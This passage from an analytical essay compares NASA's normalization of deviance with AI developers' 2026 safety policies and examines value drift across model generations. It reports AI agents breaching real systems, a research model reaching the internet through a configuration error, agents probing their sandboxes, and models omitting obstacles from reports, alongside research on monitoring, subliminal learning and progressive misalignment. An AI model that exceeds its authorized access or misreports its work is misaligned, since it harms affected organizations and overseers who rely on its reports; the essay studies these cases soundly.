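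When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes a remark that was more direct about competition, citing the rapid advance of AI and the behavior of competitors as reasons not to make commitments alone.

By the proposed test, this looks more like drift than learning, because the central commitment weakened and competition was a stated reason. But Anthropic also introduced regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap for its safety work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes these as valuable for transparency, although they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

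The test also does not capture an important difference from NASA. Marshall's managers kept flying with eroded O-rings because they believed the joint could tolerate the damage. Anthropic argued for dropping the pledge because stopping alone might make things worse, an argument that did not depend on the danger being small. Critics may find that self-serving, but it is an explicit calculation about consequences, of the kind Vaughan denied that NASA's managers had made. The change therefore looks more like a deliberate decision under competitive pressure than normalization of deviance.

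### Open changes and unwritten ones

NASA left its rule against debris unchanged while foam kept coming off the tank, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publicly changed their rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought it showed more integrity to break a commitment officially than to break it silently later. GovAI also preferred honesty to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, standards could fall across the industry as each company pointed to another, without any of them having decided on the total change.

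A public revision can still be part of a drift. The policy had reached version 3.3 by May 26, 2026, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that normally show the changes from the previous version. Several revisions could each look minor, as the extra swimmers did at the pool, so comparing each version with the one from 2023 is also useful.

Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an early draft of version 3.0. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), he thought Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. When a model crosses a fixed threshold, somebody has to decide what to do, but if a company publishes graded assessments instead, the danger can increase a little from one to the next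 without forcing a decision. The working standard could then change a great deal without anyone editing the policy.

Most of the evidence for such an unwritten change would be inside the companies. It might include:

- a test result that delayed one model but earned only a line in the report on a later one, under the same policy;
- release decisions that compared each model with the previous one instead of with a fixed requirement;
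- temporary exceptions to monitoring that nobody ended, or a growing share of actions that AI systems took without a person's approval;
- different answers from older and newer cohorts of staff about what would stop a release.

Barkett and colleagues suggest collecting the accounts of former employees such as Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI. According to their paper, several such accounts describe standards slipping as one release after another caused no visible trouble. These accounts are useful, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample, so a study of AI companies would also need to interview people who stayed. Vaughan had a similar complaint about the Presidential Commission's choice of witnesses.

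OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. This gap might be an example of normalization of deviance, if staff had come to accept less monitoring than they once thought necessary. But they may never have required wider monitoring, in which case the standard was too low from the start and did not drift.

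### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's response to the July intrusion is some of the best evidence against the claim that AI companies have normalized their risks. The company stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case what could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced these steps on August 18.

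OpenAI now requires much wider monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system flags that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. Under this rule, people who want to continue have to show that continuing is safe, as NASA's readiness reviews were supposed to require. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, applied the same principle to whole projects, saying in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Barkett and colleagues' claim about a reversed burden of proof does not fit what OpenAI did in these weeks.

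In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, for 11 days according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI looked for a cause, made a change and tested it, which NASA often failed to do with foam. But this second incident came after OpenAI had begun tightening its security, so the first round of repairs had not been enough.

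OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was a costly decision for a company raising money in a competitive market. In late September it said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

These decisions show that OpenAI will stop for a danger it recognizes, but NASA did that too after Challenger, and airlines learned from near misses when the danger was obvious. A break-in at another company is a very obvious warning. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is better evidence because the warning was less certain. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it added monitoring before it was sure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification only on September 1. By contrast, NASA had usually treated uncertainty about the O-rings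 as a reason to continue flying.

OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard if it finds the risk of proceeding unacceptable. Because the company decides what is unacceptable, the promise is easier to reinterpret over time than a fixed threshold would be.

The companies' incident reports also count in their favor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. After OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion, Anthropic said it had found that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Both searches were worthwhile, but they came after a serious failure, as did NASA's review of its old foam pictures.

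Outside evaluators got an unusually close look at OpenAI but were limited in what they could tell the public. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to the company between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the removed material. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

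This was probably a closer inspection than NASA's outside safety panel could make on its occasional visits. It still falls short of what Barkett and colleagues recommend, which is evaluators who can get access without a developer's cooperation and publish their own findings.

### The release of GPT-6.2

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI restricted them so tightly that they were less useful than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, even for permitted security work. This suggests that OpenAI still took the danger seriously.

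However, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a document describing the models' tests and risks, also reports problems. When reporting on their work, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met. In early tests they were also worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. OpenAI adjusted which requests the models would refuse and said it was investigating the omissions, which the system card discusses openly under the heading "Blocker Deception".

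Much of the card compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the new models "performed similarly" to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He replied that similar scores could mean OpenAI was losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. The comparison is useful, and OpenAI also measures dangerous capabilities against fixed thresholds. It would become a problem if OpenAI treated similarity to the last model as enough to justify a release, as NASA treated erosion "within experience base" as enough to justify another shuttle flight.

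The decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would be a good place to look for drift in unwritten standards. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles from its reports. The two decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.2 could have been much better than GPT-6.1 and still worse than GPT-6. But OpenAI could also have accepted in November what it had rejected in September. To find out, an auditor would need both models' results on the same tests and the limit OpenAI applied each time. If OpenAI never set a limit, its own staff may not be able to tell whether the standard changed.

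## Whether values could drift from one AI model to the next

Developers increasingly build each model with the help of earlier ones, so a small change in one model's behavior might pass to the next and grow. A model's values here are the stable tendencies in its behavior that people care about, such as refusing to help build a weapon or admitting that it failed at a task. These tendencies can drift whether or not the model holds values in any deeper sense.

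### How one model shapes the next

An earlier model can affect a later one in at least three ways. Developers can train the new model on text the old one wrote. They can use the old model as a grader, so that its judgments determine which of the new model's answers are rewarded in training. They can also use the old model's test results as the standard the new one has to meet.

Anthropic has said publicly that it uses earlier models to write training data and to grade answers. In 2022 its researchers introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites its own answers to fit a set of written principles, and a model judges which of two answers fits them better. When the company published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write training data and to rank possible responses, and that both can help train later versions. According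 to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 were also trained on model-written text.

For test results, the clearest public example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, which compares the model with GPT-6 Astra. But the comparison doesn't set a standard that the new model must meet, and OpenAI does not seem to have published any rule that lets a new model be slightly worse than the last.

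### A bar that moves with the last model

Suppose a developer did have such a rule, and allowed each new model to score at most half a point below its predecessor on a safety test marked out of 100. The original model scores 95. If each successor scores half a point lower than the model before it, the tenth successor scores 90, and all ten pass. With a fixed minimum score of 94, only the first two would pass.

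Real changes would go in both directions. If each model were equally likely to be half a point better or worse than the last, the changes would partly cancel, and the score would typically be about 1.6 points from where it started after ten releases and about 3.2 points away after 40. A steady loss of half a point per release would lower the score by 20 points over those 40 releases.

So the danger depends on whether some pressure keeps pushing in the same direction. For example, customers might complain that the model refuses harmless requests, and the developer could please them by giving up a little safety each time. The developer would then be treating the allowance as room to reduce safety. This corresponds to perfect copying in the earlier model of inherited norms.

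Measurement error makes the slide hard to see. On a test of 1,000 questions, the gap between two models that score about 95 has a standard error of about one point, so the test can't reliably detect a half-point decline. Detecting it with reasonable confidence would take about 15,000 questions. But the 5-point gap between the original model and its tenth successor is more than four times the standard error, so the 1,000-question test would show it clearly. Giving both models the same questions reduces the error somewhat, because models tend to miss the same ones. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for AI systems that improve themselves in cycles, likewise measures every version against the initial model.

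The questions in a fixed test can also leak into the training data, which makes the scores much less meaningful. The developer then needs a new test, and may be tempted to set the passing score at whatever the current model scores, which would make any decline so far part of the standard. The developer can avoid this by running the original model on the new test, if that model is still available.

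### Text passed along a chain

In the children's game of telephone, a message changes as players whisper it from one to the next. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran the game with six language models. They gave a model each of 20 human-written texts and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They passed each output to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, 50 times in all, and ran each chain five times.

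They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its toxicity, from the same property of the first:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is between −1 and 1, running chain after chain moves the property toward *I*/(1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor, wherever it started. The equation has the same form as the model of inherited norms, with *s* as the weight on what came before and the attractor as the standard newcomers would choose on their own.

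Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero, even when the original text was rude. Attractors were stronger when the instruction left more freedom, so "continue" changed texts more than "rephrase". The result after one step often did not predict the result after fifty. In one comparison, a Mistral model's texts were less toxic than a Llama model's after the first step, but after nine steps the Llama model's texts were much less toxic.

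Perez and colleagues never retrained the models, so only the text could drift. Their results apply most directly to a chain of AI agents that summarize instructions for one another. They also show that the models' own tendencies can determine the direction of drift, and in the case of toxicity, these tendencies made the texts less toxic.

### Traits hidden in numbers

More strangely, training can pass a trait from one model to another through data that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes said it was the cat.

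If undesirable traits can pass between models this way, a developer can't block them by reading through the training data. But the effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) could produce it only with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one experiment, a student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model.

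Cloud and colleagues also found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, the network from which developers start further training. Later results are mixed:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) passed on a letter-counting skill within one base model, but a student with a different base got 9.5 percent right, against 9.3 percent for a control.
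- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a cat-loving Qwen model's numbers led a Qwen student to name cats in 57 to 80 percent of answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none.
- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without shared starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though only in base models that had not yet had chat training.

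A shared starting point seems to make the effect much stronger, though it doesn't seem strictly necessary. Hidden traits should therefore be less of a risk for a company that trains a new base model for each generation than for one that keeps building on the same base. But changing the base gives little protection against a tendency that the old model's answers openly display, because a new model trained on those answers can copy it.

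### Several rounds of training

One round of training can't show whether a trait fades, persists or grows. Vo and colleagues followed a trait through ten rounds. They taught three copies of a small Qwen model to prefer owls and had each write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that copy write numbers to train the next one, and so on.

The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Their first students did so in 55.6 percent of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent, while the untreated model never mentioned them in 300 tries. After the first step, the rate fell by about 10 percent per generation, close to the 12 percent decline for the moderate norm in MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, though the match is probably a coincidence. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three teachers because they produced a lot of usable data,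 so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

The tenth generation of models never mentioned owls when the system prompt was removed, but their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. A behavioral test can therefore miss a preference that would appear in a different setting.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own outputs and tested whether seven traits, including flattery of the user and misalignment, changed. According to Vo and colleagues' summary, the traits mostly decayed or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew, the model's writing got worse. But to avoid mistaking noise for drift, the researchers counted a trait as changed only if it moved by at least 15 points out of 100, so the 5-point slide in the invented example would have counted as no change.

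Both experiments restarted from the original model before each round, which pulls the result back towards the original's behavior. Without that restart, the outcome can be very different. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) began with models that gave safe answers to 20 harmful requests. They added a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", to each request, and trained the model to answer the request without the cue as it would have answered with it. The updated model then supplied the answers for the next round.

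On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, Phi-4's compliance rate rose from 26 to 94 percent and Qwen3's rose from 31 to 97 percent. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", caused no such rise. In a milder version, a simulated user praised the model for refusing, and compliance still rose from 31 to as much as 64 percent. The models did as well as before on mathematics and following instructions, so ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the change.

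This is the best evidence that repeated training can steadily make a model more dangerous even when nothing in the first round looks dangerous. But it is close to a worst case, because the researchers reported the stage of training with the highest scores, and randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect. The rounds were also small updates to a single model, not successive releases with tests in between.

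*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a well-behaved teacher model could correct a misaligned student, while a misaligned teacher only partly passed on its faults. Keeping an older model as the teacher might therefore slow drift, if the older model was better behaved.

Human writing may help too. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, trained eight models for five generations on a shared pool of each other's writing. The models drifted together towards a style with fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), but they drifted more slowly when human writing made up a quarter or half of the pool. In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), models that learned from synthetic answers got steadily worse over four generations compared with a control trained on human data. Neither study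 measured values, but both suggest that material from outside the chain of models can limit drift.

### Conventions among models

Models also influence each other while in use. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a model in a group and paired them at random. Each copy in a pair picked a name from a list of ten, and both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy was given only its own last five rounds and was not told it was part of a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one name by about the 15th round.

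Some names won more often than expected by chance, even when single copies showed no preference at the start. So testing one copy doesn't always show what a group will do. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival name. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the name.

Apart from these added agents, the groups kept their original members, so the experiment does not show whether newcomers would have inherited the convention. *Searching for Structure* (2024) comes closer to testing this, because each generation of language-model learners learns part of an artificial language from the previous one, but it concerns vocabulary rather than standards of behavior. Nobody seems to have repeated Jacobs and Campbell's experiment with AI models. Conventions may also form less easily than the 15-round result suggests.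 In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), only a minority of groups had reached a single convention after about 200 rounds.

### A fixed text and changing readers

A developer could avoid much of this drift by training every model from the same written document instead of from its predecessor. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each company's models should behave, could serve this purpose. Each company revises its document but publishes the revisions, so anyone can compare versions.

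But a model has to interpret the document before using it to write training data or rank answers, and two models may interpret it differently. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive versions of commercial models review the same scientific papers under the same instructions. When the models were told that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted and that their ratings should match, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92 percent of the papers and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent. With no guidance about strictness, two versions of Google's Gemini accepted 92 and 29 percent. Changing the wording of the instructions moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, much less than changing the model did.

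The sample was only about two dozen papers, and reviewing papers isn't the same as judging safety. The newer Claude was also stricter, so a shift in interpretation doesn't have to be towards leniency. Still, a developer that upgraded its grader and its model together could not tell from the scores which of them had changed. It could find out by having the old and new graders mark the same answers, including some that people have already judged.

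As with NASA's debris rule, a fixed text makes drift easier to prove, but somebody still has to compare behavior with the text.

### Models and human cohorts

A developer that keeps its old models' weights can put the same question to the first model and the tenth at the same time, without relying on anyone's memory. This is the biggest practical difference between AI models and human cohorts, since nobody can bring back the NASA engineers of 1981 as they were then and ask them about foam.

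Outsiders can do this only while the company offers the old model, and the service they test may include more than the model itself. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration of a model with an existing name. But between June and August, a supposedly unchanged Claude model began refusing two veterinary test questions. A safety filter outside the model might explain this, but the cause is unknown.

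Other differences make models more vulnerable to drift. An organization replaces its engineers gradually, but a new model can replace the old one everywhere within days, in millions of identical copies, so a small change in its tendencies reaches every user. But people decide how to train each model and test it before release, so they have a chance to reverse a change they notice. Values could still drift between models if the staff missed or accepted the changes, and their own working standards might be drifting too.

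### What has happened across real releases

Researchers have begun to track individual values across successive released models, mostly open ones. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety to three successive generations of four model lines. Scores changed by an average of 8 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 points expected from chance alone, and 47.5 percent of the changes were for the worse.

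Truthfulness fell by an average of 3.1 points per generation, but the scores, in percent, varied a great deal between lines:

| Model line | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 41.8 | 39.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen | 42.5 | 51.3 | 24.7 |
| Mistral | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemma | 44.8 | 35.2 | 29.7 |

Only Gemma's score fell both times, and Yi ended higher than it began. Of the 20 such series (five tests for each of the four lines), four fell at both steps and five rose at both, roughly what coin tosses would give. This pattern looks more like large, irregular changes than a steady decline, though three generations are too few to rule out a slow one. The models were also small, each test had only 200 questions, and Fan and colleagues had altered four of the five tests.

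*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) lists other work of this kind. A 2026 study by Naser comes closest to an answer. It traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. None of the listed studies states how small a change it could have detected, which matters if the steps are only half a point. *IatroBench* (2026) compared how often three GPT models withheld medical information, but its authors considered the samples too small to show a trend.

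Researchers have followed values through successive releases, but none of these studies shows that a later model inherited a changed value from an earlier one. Between generations, developers also change the base model, the human-written data and their own goals, and any of these could explain a difference in values. To test for inheritance, a developer could train two versions of a new model, one with its predecessor's outputs and grades and one without, and compare the values of both with the predecessor's. Outsiders could try this with small open models, but only the companies have the data and old weights for the leading commercial models.
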